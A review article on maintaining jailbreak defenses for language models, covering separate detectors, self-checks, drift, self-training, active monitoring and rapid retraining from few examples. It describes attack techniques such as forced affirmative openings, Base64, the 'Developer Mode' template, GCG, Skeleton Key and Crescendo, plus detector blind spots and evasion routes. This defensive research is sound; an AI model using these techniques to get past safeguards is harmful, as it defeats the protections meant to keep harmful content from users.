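# Keeping LLM Jailbreak Defenses Current: Separate Detectors and Self-Checking Models

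## What jailbreak defenses do and what it means to keep one current

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to produce content its safety training or other safeguards should have blocked. Jailbreak defenses recognise such inputs, or the answers they lead to, and stop the exchange before the user receives the content. People post new jailbreaks on public websites, and researchers write programs that search for them, so a defense that worked well at release can miss a growing share of attacks some months later and need updating.

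Some jailbreak defenses run a separate detector alongside the model. The operator can keep the detector current by retraining it or rewriting its rules. Other defenses, called self-checks, use the model's own ability to recognise a harmful request. Self-checks are attractive because if the model improves with every release, the defense should improve too, without separate maintenance.

### Safety training and how jailbreaks get past it

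In pretraining, developers train a large language model (LLM) to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of text, some of it harmful. Safety training comes later and teaches the model to refuse certain requests. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu et al., 2024) describes two common methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the training on harmful instructions paired with refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which of two answers human annotators prefer, then train the LLM to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The survey also collects experiments in which further training on as few as 100 or 340 harmful examples undid much of the safety training, which suggests that safety training suppresses harmful capabilities without removing them.

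Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′. In their running example, P asks what tools are needed to cut down a stop sign, and the models of the time refused to answer. One P′ adds an instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely! Here's", because a refusal would be very unlikely to follow those words. Another P′ asks the same question in Base64, a standard encoding that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

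The added opening exploits what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. Training rewards the model for following instructions and continuing text plausibly as well as for being safe, and the attacker sets these aims against each other. Base64 exploits mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so the model can read an encoded request without having learned to refuse it. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not fix either problem, and that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they guard. The systems they tested are long out of date, but their explanation is still used. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies it to compound attacks, on the hypothesis that techniques a model withstands one at a time can succeed in combination.

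A request can be harmful in its content, disguised in its form, or both. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) splits a malicious prompt into a payload, the harmful question or instruction, and an exploit, the wording that gets it past the model's safety training. Many exploits are reusable. One that was popular in 2023 told ChatGPT to act as though it were in a "Developer Mode" and ended with a blank for the user's request. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduces an openly available detector, calls direct harmful prompts "vanilla" and disguised ones "adversarial". It reports that earlier open detectors were much worse at spotting harm in adversarial prompts.

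An exploit can also surround a harmless payload, such as a request for a cake recipe made through a role-play template, and researchers disagree on how to label such a prompt. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 moderation and detection systems, labels it harmless because the intent is harmless. By that standard, the median dedicated jailbreak detector wrongly flagged 50.4% of harmless requests in jailbreak-like form, against 14.2% for general-purpose LLMs prompted to act as judges. Piet and colleagues worry about the opposite confusion, in which a detector reacts to a toxic payload although the prompt contains no exploit. Two detectors can therefore have very different error rates partly because their designers set out to catch different things.

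### Where a defense keeps its information about attacks

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of jailbreak guardrails, sorts defenses along six dimensions, including the stage at which a defense acts (before, during or after the model writes its answer) and its mechanism (fixed rules, a statistical classifier or another LLM). A cruder division is more useful for keeping defenses current. It groups them by where they store the information that separates jailbreaks from harmless inputs, since an update has to change that information.

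A detector is a separate model or algorithm that labels prompts, answers or whole exchanges as harmful or harmless. It keeps its information about attacks in its own weights, rules or stored examples, outside the protected model (the LLM that answers users). Detectors range from lists of forbidden phrases to fine-tuned LLMs such as WildGuard and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Constitutional Classifiers learn from synthetic examples generated from written rules. In its developers' test, WildGuard cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%. One reason to use a separate detector is that an operator can update a small classifier far more often than a frontier LLM. Retraining a frontier LLM is slow and expensive, so, as Piet and colleagues point out, its safety training often lags months behind the newest attacks.

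A self-check uses the protected model's own judgement or internal signals to recognise a jailbreak, so it draws on what the model learned in pretraining and safety training. Self-checks come in three kinds.

The simplest defense is to ask a model whether a text is harmful. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and Hull (2023) do this by giving a finished answer to another instance of an LLM, with no extra training. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) describes a check that runs while the model is still writing. At regular intervals, the system inserts a question about whether the text so far is harmful. If the model answers yes, the system backtracks and generates something safer.

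A defense can also read the model's internal signals, such as activations, gradients or the probability of the first output word, without asking the model a question. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses the scores that the model assigns to every possible first token of its answer. Toxic and harmless prompts produce different patterns of scores, and a sparse logistic regression (a weighted sum that uses only some of the scores) classifies the prompt from these patterns. Reading internal signals usually requires access to the model's inner workings, which outsiders do not have for a closed commercial model.

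The remaining kind of defense trains the model to check itself. *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) proposes a special token that the model learns to associate with harmfulness, so that it acts as an "implicit judge" of its own output as it writes. Because the token is part of the normal output, the check adds no computation when the model answers users.

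The same LLM, such as GPT-5.4, can be a detector when it screens prompts for another model and a self-check when it screens its own. Yi and colleagues note that a guard model works regardless of which LLM it protects, while self-correction depends on the protected model's own ability and may fail if that model has had poor safety training.

Some systems mix the families. Hu and colleagues' regression uses signals from the protected model, but its weights come from labelled examples, so part of its information about attacks is stored outside the model. *JailbreaksOverTime* mixes them more deliberately, pairing a trained prompt classifier with a monitor. The monitor separates a suspected exploit from its payload, attaches the exploit to several questions known to be harmful, and checks whether an LLM answers the combined prompts. Unlike the classifier, which learns from examples of jailbreaks,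 the monitor needs none because it tests what the exploit does to a model.

### Three meanings of "adaptable"

Attacks change in several ways. Drift is gradual change over time in the jailbreaks and harmless requests that a defense receives. A new technique is an attack whose form differs sharply from everything used to build the defense. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defense. Much of the published evidence does not cover adaptive attackers. Piet and colleagues, for instance, assume an attacker who either does not know about the detector or does not try to evade it.

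People call a defense adaptable in at least three senses, and a defense can have one without the others.

A jailbreak defense may catch attacks it was never shown, without being changed. Testing this means holding back whole attack techniques until the evaluation. Wang and colleagues judge that fixed rules do poorly on unseen attacks and that trained classifiers generalise better. However, nearly all defenses share some blind spots. When Waibl and colleagues spelled out requests in ASCII art (letters drawn with keyboard characters), the median system detected 11.6% of them, and 17 of 19 systems detected less than half.

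A defense may instead be easy to change. The work includes collecting and labelling examples, running the computation, and testing before release. A list of forbidden phrases is very easy to change, since its owner can add a line in a minute, but it is close to useless against wording that nobody has listed.

Finally, a defense may improve when the protected model improves, without a separate update. This property, which we can call inherited adaptability, is why some hope that self-checks need no maintenance. It differs from catching unseen attacks, because a self-check that misses a new technique today will keep missing it until a better model arrives. A better model may also not bring the right improvement. *BELLS-O* allows a rough comparison using six pairs of LLMs, each from the same family, with one model newer or larger than the other. The newer or larger model had a lower false alarm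 rate in five pairs, but in three of those five it also caught fewer jailbreaks. For example, GPT-5.4 flagged 12.5% of harmless prompts, down from 15.9% for GPT-5.2, but its detection rate also fell, from 90.5% to 86.4%. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b caught 88.2% of jailbreaks, against 67.3% for the smaller model in its pair, but raised more false alarms. This evidence is indirect because the LLMs were judging prompts as outside detectors, not guarding themselves. The jailbreak figures also come from a single run. Still, the results suggest that a model upgrade can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, so it is ambiguous to say only that a defense "improves".

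### Counting errors

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of jailbreaks that a defense fails to flag. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Most detectors give each input a score and flag those that score above a threshold the operator picks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so either rate means little without the other. In *BELLS-O*, the commercial detector Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate for jailbreaks, at 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. Comparing miss rates at a fixed, low false alarm rate is more informative, and Piet and colleagues do this. Hu and colleagues write that existing toxicity detectors look much weaker when compared this way.

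The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer from the defended system. An attempt succeeds only if the defense lets it through and the protected model then complies, so the attack success rate can be well below the miss rate. The rate can be misleading when researchers test a model without its usual filters. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) finds that current moderation systems can often block most existing jailbreaks, so published success rates may be too high for real deployments. Researchers also define success differently. Some search the answer for stock phrases of refusal, others ask an LLM to grade it, and Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer, whatever its quality. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that because of differences like these, many conclusions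 about which system is safer rest on comparisons of unlike quantities. A lower attack success rate after an update is weak evidence that the defense improved unless the attempts and the judge stayed the same.

The last common measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of jailbreaks caught, or one minus the miss rate. F1 reaches 1 only when a detector makes no errors. Unlike the miss rate and the false alarm rate, precision and F1 depend on how common jailbreaks are in the data.

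Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks and the rest are harmless. Its detector catches 99% of the jailbreaks.

| False alarm rate | Jailbreaks caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 49.8% |

At a false alarm rate of 1%, about ten of every eleven flagged prompts are harmless. Catching the last ten jailbreaks would raise the share of correct flags only from 9.0% to 9.1%. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.011%. This problem doesn't show up in F1 on an ordinary test set. The detector in the first row scores 0.99 on equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, but 0.17 on the day's real traffic.

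Real detectors for prompt injection, a related attack, give similar results. Prompt injection is text that tries to override an application's instructions, often from inside a document or web page. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained two neural detectors for it that scored above 0.98 on F1, then calculated their precision at the example's ratio of 999 harmless inputs per attack. Only 7.0% of one detector's flags and 3.8% of the other's would be correct. With one attack in every ten inputs, the figures would be 89.3% and 81.3%.

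A detector's precision also depends on the kind of harmless input it receives. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports results for one detector on data in which 2% of cases are attacks. The detector's precision was 11.7% when all the other cases were ordinary harmless ones and 3.9% when all of them were hard negatives, harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. A false alarm rate measured on easy chat questions is therefore a poor guide to the rate on a service whose users are, for example, security engineers.

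The same arithmetic applies to updates. Suppose a new technique accounts for 50 of the day's 1,000 jailbreaks and the current detector misses every one. An update that catches all 50 but raises the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.2% also flags 999 more harmless prompts a day. Whether the update is worthwhile depends on what the 50 attackers are asking for and what happens after a prompt is flagged. If the conversation goes to a reviewer, the extra false alarms take up staff time. If the detector blocks the prompt, the model never sees it, and the user loses the chance to clear up a misunderstanding. Shire and Kim observe that a refusal from the model itself sometimes leaves that chance open.

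## Measuring and correcting gradual drift in a detector

A detector's miss rate can rise as attacks drift, even if the detector hasn't changed. Measuring this rise requires dated jailbreaks. Real user traffic would be the best source, but model providers keep it private, and most public collections of jailbreaks are undated. Piet and colleagues therefore built JailbreaksOverTime, a dataset of about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023.

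### A dated record of attacks

Most of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted reusable exploits and voted them up or down. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site's voting data and kept 76 exploits, leaving out any that needed several turns or had no blank for the payload.

The archive shows which exploits were popular but not what people typed into chatbots, so Piet and colleagues simulated those prompts. They treated the day an exploit had the most net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as its first appearance. For each day, they then drew ten exploits, and each draw had an even chance of imitating a novice or an experienced user. A novice picks an exploit with probability proportional to its net votes. An experienced user follows trends, so the probability is proportional to how fast the votes are rising. This gave 3,000 dated jailbreaks,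 each with its own harmful request so that a detector could not succeed by memorising the requests.

Another 900 or so came from JailbreakHub, a collection gathered from Discord, Reddit and prompt-sharing sites. Its labels were poor, since only about a third of the 2,674 distinct prompts marked as jailbreaks were reusable exploits. Many of the rest were role-play stories written for a single purpose. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a log of real chatbot conversations, in which Piet and colleagues found 54 unlabelled jailbreaks.

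About three quarters of the jailbreaks are therefore repeats of 76 templates with new payloads, roughly 40 repeats per template. Much of the drift in the data is a change in the mix of a few dozen templates, which is probably easier to follow than drift on a service where attackers write something new each time.

To measure the effect of drift, Piet and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to classify prompts from the first month, and did not update it afterward. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A service that receives 1,000 jailbreaks a day would go from missing 2 a day to missing 55. The detector's confidence scores for jailbreaks fell gradually over the period.

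Harmless traffic drifts too. Operators usually set a detector's threshold by scoring a sample of harmless prompts and choosing the cutoff that gives an acceptable false alarm rate. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that the threshold may miss this target once the harmless traffic changes, and that curated test prompts can differ a great deal from real chatbot traffic. Piet and colleagues mostly compare detectors at a fixed false alarm rate, which leaves out the problem of choosing the right threshold in advance for next week's traffic.

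### Retraining on the detector's own labels

The obvious remedy is to have people label new prompts every week and retrain the detector on them, but labelling at that scale is expensive. Piet and colleagues tried a cheaper method called self-training, in which the detector supplies the labels:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the operator trains a detector on them.
2. During the following week, the detector labels every new prompt as a jailbreak or harmless.
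3. The operator adds these prompts to the training set and treats the detector's labels as correct.
4. The operator trains a new detector on the enlarged set and uses it for the next week, then repeats the cycle from step 2.

A detector can learn from its own labels because each label applies to a whole prompt, including parts that are new. Suppose a new exploit adds an instruction to answer in two voices to the familiar "Developer Mode" story. The detector flags the prompt because of the story, and retraining on that label teaches it to associate the two-voice instruction with jailbreaks too. If later exploits use the instruction without the story, the retrained detector might catch them.

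This works only when each week's attacks overlap with those of the week before. Work on image classifiers shows how much the overlap matters. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020), a classifier trained on older data was 75% accurate on a later set of portraits. Self-training directly on the later set raised this only to 77%, whereas self-training in stages, through the images in between, reached 84%. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) writes one stage as choosing the classifier f that minimises

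Σ ℓ(f(x), h(x))

over the new unlabelled examples x, where h(x) is the previous classifier's label and ℓ measures the disagreement between the two. The true label appears nowhere in this sum. If the examples change a lot between stages, h(x) is often wrong and the new classifier learns the errors.

In JailbreaksOverTime, the changes were small enough for a detector to keep up by retraining on its own labels. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector that was never retrained caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period. With weekly retraining on its own labels it caught 99.7%, the same as with human labels for every prompt. Piet and colleagues repeated this comparison ten times with different random seeds. The uncertainty was about 2 percentage points for the fixed detector and less than 0.1 for the retrained ones, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. The gap was wider in the last month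 of data, at 94.5% against 99.7%. However, a false alarm rate of 0.1% is only about 20 of the dataset's harmless prompts, a small number for setting a large service's threshold.

### When self-training fails

The method is sensitive to how much human-labelled data it starts with. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught under different schedules. With only one week of initial data, the self-trained detector could not reach a false alarm rate of 0.1%, so most of the comparison uses 0.3%.

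| Initial human-labelled data | Retraining | False alarm rate | Never retrained | Retrained on human labels | Retrained on own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One month | Weekly | 0.3% | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| One week | Every two months | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.6% | 95.5% |

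One week of data is too little to train a detector well, and retraining the detector on its own labels carries its mistakes forward. Less frequent retraining makes this worse because the attacks have changed more by the time the detector labels them. At a 1% false alarm rate, a detector that started with one week of data caught 97.5% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 96.3% with retraining every two months, compared with 98.0% without retraining. With a full month of initial data, the retraining interval mattered much less, and monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining on the last month of the dataset. An operator with a fixed labelling budget should probably spend it on the initial set. Apart from the main comparison, these figures come from single runs, so small differences between them may not mean much.

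Trying to save computation by retraining only on the most uncertain prompts also failed. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught 99.8% of jailbreaks when retrained on all the data, 97.8% with the most uncertain half of each week's data, and 96.8% with the most uncertain tenth. Without any retraining it caught 98.0%, better than with either subset. Choosing uncertain cases works poorly here because the detector labels its own training data, and those are the cases it is most likely to get wrong. It is a sensible way to save effort when people do the labelling.

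How well self-training works also depends on the detector's size and design. TinyLlama, which is about a third the size of the 3-billion-parameter model, improved only from 93.5% to 94.6% with its own labels, but reached 99.7% with human labels. When Piet and colleagues froze the 3-billion-parameter model and trained only a small classifier on top of it, self-training lowered the catch rate from 96.4% to 95.6%, while human labels raised it to 99.9%. Both detectors could learn the new attacks from human labels, but their own labels were not accurate enough for self-training to help much. Each retraining also takes more compute than the last, because it uses all the data collected so far.

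A new attack technique is a more serious problem than any of these. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), an unmodified Llama Guard detector blocked 72% of plain harmful prompts but only 12% of the same kind of prompt in Base64. Such a detector would label most Base64 attacks harmless, and a new detector trained on those labels would learn the same error. Some systems therefore retrain in response to specific triggers rather than only on a fixed schedule. SESG, the production guardrail in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), retrains only after a confirmed trigger.

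The evidence for self-training is also narrow. The attacks date from 2023, when a popular exploit could be a paragraph of role-play copied from a website. They are all single messages written by people to work with any payload, so the study doesn't show how fast multi-turn or single-purpose attacks drift. It also leaves out adaptive attackers, and self-training gives them another way to attack. An attacker who finds wording that the detector labels harmless could send many variants of it, and each would enter the training set labeled harmless.

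### Recognising a jailbreak by its effect

Piet and colleagues expected that techniques unlike anything in their data would eventually appear, so they paired the detector with a method they call active monitoring. It tests what a suspected exploit does to a model.

The monitor first checks the model's answer to a user's prompt with OpenAI's moderation service, which flags harmful text by category. If the answer is harmless, the monitor drops the prompt. This removes most traffic and keeps costs down. For the remaining prompts, GPT-4o-mini separates the suspected exploit from its payload, which it did correctly in 95% of tests. The monitor then inserts ten other harmful requests into the exploit, one at a time and each for a different type of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to Mistral-7B, a small open model. If the ten answers contain at least five types of harm, the monitor reports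 a jailbreak.

Counting types of harm instead of harmful answers avoids mistaking a prompt written for one purpose for an exploit that works with many payloads. If the original prompt is a long story, the model may continue the story instead of answering the inserted request. All ten answers are then harmful in the same way, so the count is one. If the suspected exploit does nothing, the model refuses and the count stays near zero. The count is high only when the exploit works with many payloads.

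Active monitoring was the weaker method on the dataset. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts, against 99.8% for the self-trained detector. It did better on attacks that the dataset did not contain. Piet and colleagues generated 1,600 prompts with AutoDAN and 1,200 with GCG, two programs that search for jailbreaks automatically. GCG, for example, adds a string of characters, often nonsensical in appearance, chosen to make a harmful answer more likely. Among the prompts that drew a harmful answer, active monitoring caught 51% of the AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the GCG attacks, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%.

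The monitor's advantage is large, but it still missed about half of the successful AutoDAN attacks, mostly because GPT-4o-mini failed to identify which part of a partly nonsensical prompt was the exploit. The moderation service also sometimes flagged answers to harmless prompts when they contained words such as "wound" or "abuse". The choice of test model probably matters too, because the monitor would miss an exploit that works on the protected model but not on Mistral-7B.

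Active monitoring is also slow, because it can start only after a harmful answer and then needs up to ten more answers from the test model. It is therefore better suited to finding new attacks than to blocking known ones. An analyst could review what it finds and add the confirmed cases to the detector's training set. In JailbreaksOverTime, it would have caught about 43% of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed. Using both methods raised the catch rate from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false alarm rate from 1.0% to 1.1%. At 999,000 harmless prompts a day, that is about 1,000 more false alarms a day for one more jailbreak caught in every thousand. The main reason to use the monitor is therefore to catch new techniques, which make up very little of those totals.

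### Statistical alarms for an unseen attack source

Active monitoring judges one prompt at a time. One odd attack may be chance, but a dozen in a row suggest something new. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical test of whether a stream of attack prompts could have come from any one of the known "sources", where a source is an attack method applied to a particular model.

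Their test reads the protected model's activations for each prompt and compresses them to at most 32 numbers. For each known source k, it then computes a score Sₖ(x), the squared distance of prompt x from the source's average, adjusted for how much prompts from that source normally vary. To judge whether a score is unusually high, the test compares it with the scores of nₖ calibration prompts, which are examples from source k held back from the fitting:

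pₖ(x) = (1 + number of calibration prompts scoring at least Sₖ(x)) ÷ (nₖ + 1)

The result is a conformal p-value. If there are 99 calibration prompts and none lies as far out as the new prompt, the p-value is 1/100. If a prompt comes from source k, the chance that its p-value is u or less is at most u. This holds for any distribution of scores, provided the new prompt and the calibration prompts are drawn in the same way.

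Persist-3, one version of the test, converts each p-value to −log pₖ(x), which is large when the prompt fits source k badly, and averages this over the last ten prompts. It then takes the smallest average among the known sources, which is the evidence against the best match. If this number stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row, Persist-3 raises an alarm. It uses the smallest average because a stream of GCG attacks fits every other known method badly even though GCG itself is known, so a stream should count as new only if even its closest match fits badly.

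Qian and colleagues prove that the chance of detection approaches one as the window grows, provided the new source is far enough from every known one. Let Δ be the margin by which the average evidence against the nearest known source exceeds the threshold. Their bound guarantees detection with probability 1 − η at a given moment once the window length W satisfies

W ≥ (b² ÷ 2Δ²) × log(LK ÷ η)

where K is the number of known sources, L = 3 is the number of consecutive crossings, and b is the logarithm of the number of calibration prompts plus one. With eight known sources, 99 calibration prompts for each and a margin of 1, a 90% guarantee needs a window of nearly 60 prompts. Halving the margin raises this to more than 230. The experiments used a window of ten, for which the bound would often promise nothing, so the measured rates are a better guide.

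The experiments covered eleven attack methods and four open models. In each run, Qian and colleagues hid one method, set the threshold using only the others, and switched the stream to the hidden method halfway through 1,000 prompts. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the hidden methods and raised no false alarms on 1,835 streams from a single known source. SR-DKW, an alternative that accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected 64.8%, also with no false alarms on those streams. Across the eleven methods, the margin had a correlation of 0.98 with detection success. New attacks that resemble an old one in the model's activations are harder to recognize as new, though an existing detector may also have a better chance of catching them.

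Qian and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks through two existing detectors, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and MTK (from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, 2026). Under their rule, every prompt after an alarm goes to stricter review. Persist-3 raised the share of successful attacks stopped from 30.4% to 37.4% for Prompt Guard 2, and from 39.7% to 47.1% for MTK. These figures assume that review always prevents the harmful answer. Because the rule can only add interventions, some gain was guaranteed if an alarm fired before an attack the detector had missed. Of every 100 extra prompts sent to review, five to eight were attacks that would have succeeded.

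The biggest gap in this evidence is that every stream consisted entirely of attack prompts. The false alarms were known attacks that looked new, so they don't show how often the test would disturb ordinary users. On real traffic, another detector would first have to pick out the suspicious prompts, and a new technique that got past that detector would never reach the test. The test also works less well when attackers mix methods. When the stream alternated between a known and an unseen source, Persist-3 raised an alarm in 45% of the unseen stretches when each lasted 12 prompts, but in only 8% when each lasted three. Qian and colleagues did not test an attacker who watches for alarms and adapts.

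An alarm also leaves the detector unchanged. The operator still has to collect examples of the new source and add them to the calibration data, a step Qian and colleagues describe but do not evaluate. A new protected model would also need its own calibration, because each source is tied to one model's activations.

### Reweighting several detectors

An operator who runs several detectors can respond to drift by relying more on whichever is doing best, without retraining any of them. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) does this with a standard method from online learning. Its ensemble has three detectors, which the paper calls experts. Two are versions of Llama Guard, one stricter than the other about borderline content, and the third is a 43-billion-parameter model from Nvidia.

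Every expert i starts with a weight wᵢ of 1. When a prompt or an answer arrives, the system picks one expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and uses that expert's label. It then receives feedback on the correct label, computes each expert's loss, and updates the weights:

wᵢ ← wᵢ × exp(−η × lossᵢ)

The learning rate η controls how quickly the weights adjust. Ghosh and colleagues used 0.05. If an error counts as a loss of 1, an expert that has made 20 more errors than another has about 37% of the other's weight, and one that has made 60 more has about 5%.

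The guarantee limits regret, which is the system's expected total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight. With K experts, regret grows no faster than √(T log K), up to a constant. Ignoring that constant, the bound for three experts is about 105 after 10,000 rounds and about 1,050 after a million, or roughly 0.01 and 0.001 per round. The bound holds for any sequence of inputs, including an adversarial one, so it is useful when nobody can predict how attacks will change.

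However, regret compares the system only with the best expert in the ensemble. If a new technique fools all three experts, regret can be zero while every attack gets through, and the operator has to add an expert that recognises the technique. The standard rule is also slow to shift weight between experts. If one expert has made 200 fewer errors than another and then starts to do worse, it keeps the larger weight until the other has made up all 200. Ghosh and colleagues observed this delay and added random noise to the weights, which let the system switch sooner when the best expert changed.

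Unlike self-training, the method needs feedback on the correct label. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a human compliance team provide it, with an LLM judge as a cheaper but less reliable substitute. Because this feedback will not always be available and running every expert on every prompt costs too much, they propose alternating between short adaptation phases, with feedback and all the experts running, and much longer phases in which the current best expert works alone while staff monitor it. A new attack that arrives during a long phase does not affect the weights until the next adaptation phase.

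Counting every error equally also causes a problem when attacks are rare. On a day with 1,000 jailbreaks and 999,000 harmless prompts, an expert that misses half of the jailbreaks but has a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes 1,499 errors. One that catches 99% of the jailbreaks with a false alarm rate of 1% makes 10,000. The update rule would soon favour the first, which lets 500 jailbreaks through instead of 10. An operator who wants fewer misses has to decide how much larger the loss for a miss should be than the loss for a false alarm.

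Ghosh and colleagues tested reweighting on OpenAI's moderation dataset, a collection of ordinary harmful and harmless text, with GPT-4 providing the feedback. The system's performance approached that of the best expert over time. They also tried two automated jailbreak methods on individual models, and fine-tuning made those models more resistant to one of them. But they left testing the whole adaptive system against attacks to future work, so their results do not establish how well reweighting copes with jailbreaks.

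## Retraining a detector on a new attack technique

The methods for handling drift cannot make a detector recognise a technique that it misses. The operator needs correctly labelled examples to do that, but may have only a handful when someone first notices the attack.

Published systems get around this shortage by generating more examples. The full procedure has seven steps, although not every system includes all of them:

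1. Confirm the failure: the detector let the attack through, and the request really was harmful.
2. Collect examples from user reports, monitoring, paid testers, research papers or public forums.
3. Generate variants. An LLM writes many more prompts that apply the same technique to other harmful requests.
4. Add harmless look-alikes, which resemble the attack in form or topic but ask for nothing harmful. Without them, the detector may learn to flag everything that looks similar.
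5. Retrain the detector.
6. Check it on the new technique, on older attacks and on harmless inputs.
7. Release it, and keep the previous version in case the new one has to be withdrawn.

### Learning a technique from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) first set out this approach in *Rapid Response*. They observed that attackers had publicly broken many new defenses within hours of release. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block a whole class of them after seeing a few examples, instead of trying to build a defense that resists every attack.

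Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, covers six attack strategies:

- PAIR has an attacking LLM rewrite a prompt repeatedly until it works.
- ReNeLLM places the harmful request inside another task, such as completing a table or a computer program.
- Skeleton Key asks the model to attach a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing.
- Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests.
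- Crescendo steers a conversation towards a forbidden topic over several turns.
- Cipher encodes the request.

Peng and colleagues ran each strategy on three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. The first set supplied examples for the defender to learn from, and the second tested the defense against the same strategy. For the third, they altered the strategy to imitate an attacker who modifies a jailbreak once the original stops working. The Cipher strategy, for example, used a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes in the first two sets and Morse code in the third.

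The protected models were GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B, each behind a Llama Guard 2 detector that screened prompts. Peng and colleagues assumed that the operator can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, but not in time to stop it. To generate variants, they gave a larger Llama model one observed jailbreak and asked it to summarise the strategy, then to write a new prompt that used the strategy for a different harmful request. They made 1,000 such attempts for each strategy and compared five ways of using the results:

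- Fine-tuning trains the detector on the observed jailbreaks, the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- An LLM writes regular expressions, which are patterns of characters, and the system blocks any prompt that matches one.
- A logistic regression classifies prompts from their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.
- The system puts the five most similar known jailbreaks or variants into the detector's own prompt as examples.
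- An LLM writes a reminder about ethical principles, which the system attaches to the user's prompt before the protected model reads it.

Fine-tuning worked best. With one observed example of each strategy, it cut the average attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on altered versions of them.

Regular expressions also did well on the unaltered strategies, with a more than 15-fold reduction from one example, but they lost much more of their effect on altered attacks, probably because they match only the surface of a text. Peng and colleagues' procedure accepts a pattern if it matches the known jailbreak and none of a set of harmless prompts, so a pattern can pass by matching a phrase that happens to recur in the examples. An attacker can then evade the pattern with the same strategy by misspelling that phrase or switching to another code. A fine-tuned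 detector can instead respond to what the prompt is meant to achieve. The embedding-based classifier also lost much of its effect on altered attacks, even though embeddings carry information about meaning, perhaps because the embedding model stays fixed and only the simple classifier on top of it is trained.

### What the variants contribute

A single jailbreak contains the technique along with many accidental features, such as its topic, its length and the names in its story. A detector cannot learn from one example which of these matter. Training it on variants that keep the technique and change the other features can help it learn to detect the technique.

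Peng and colleagues tested this by changing the number of variants. The average success rate of original and altered attacks against the fine-tuned detector fell from 12% without variants to about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts per strategy. When they used fewer variants, they repeated the data to keep the training set the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples rather than from more training. More variants also roughly halved the attack success rate against regular expressions and the embedding classifier. The attached reminder hardly benefited, although without variants it had done better than both fine-tuning and regular expressions. An operator with one example and no time to generate more might use a reminder as a stopgap.

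The quality of the generator mattered less. Among models ranging from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, using the strongest instead of the weakest lowered the success rate of attacks against the fine-tuned detector by about 40%, but the improvement was not steady.

The generator got some variants wrong. For one Skeleton Key variant, it was supposed to write a request for bomb-making instructions. It instead wrote a request for help building an emergency warning device from household items, which was still labeled a jailbreak. Training on mistakes like this teaches a detector to flag the form of an attack regardless of whether the request is harmful.

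The evidence on false alarms is weaker than the evidence on attacks. Peng and colleagues reset the fine-tuned detector's threshold so that the system refused as many of the training prompts as it had before. All five methods still raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from WildChat, the log of chatbot conversations, though fine-tuning raised it least. However, the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, and they suspect that Llama Guard 2 had not been trained on it before. Fine-tuning's smaller increase could therefore partly reflect the detector's new familiarity with how WildChat users write.

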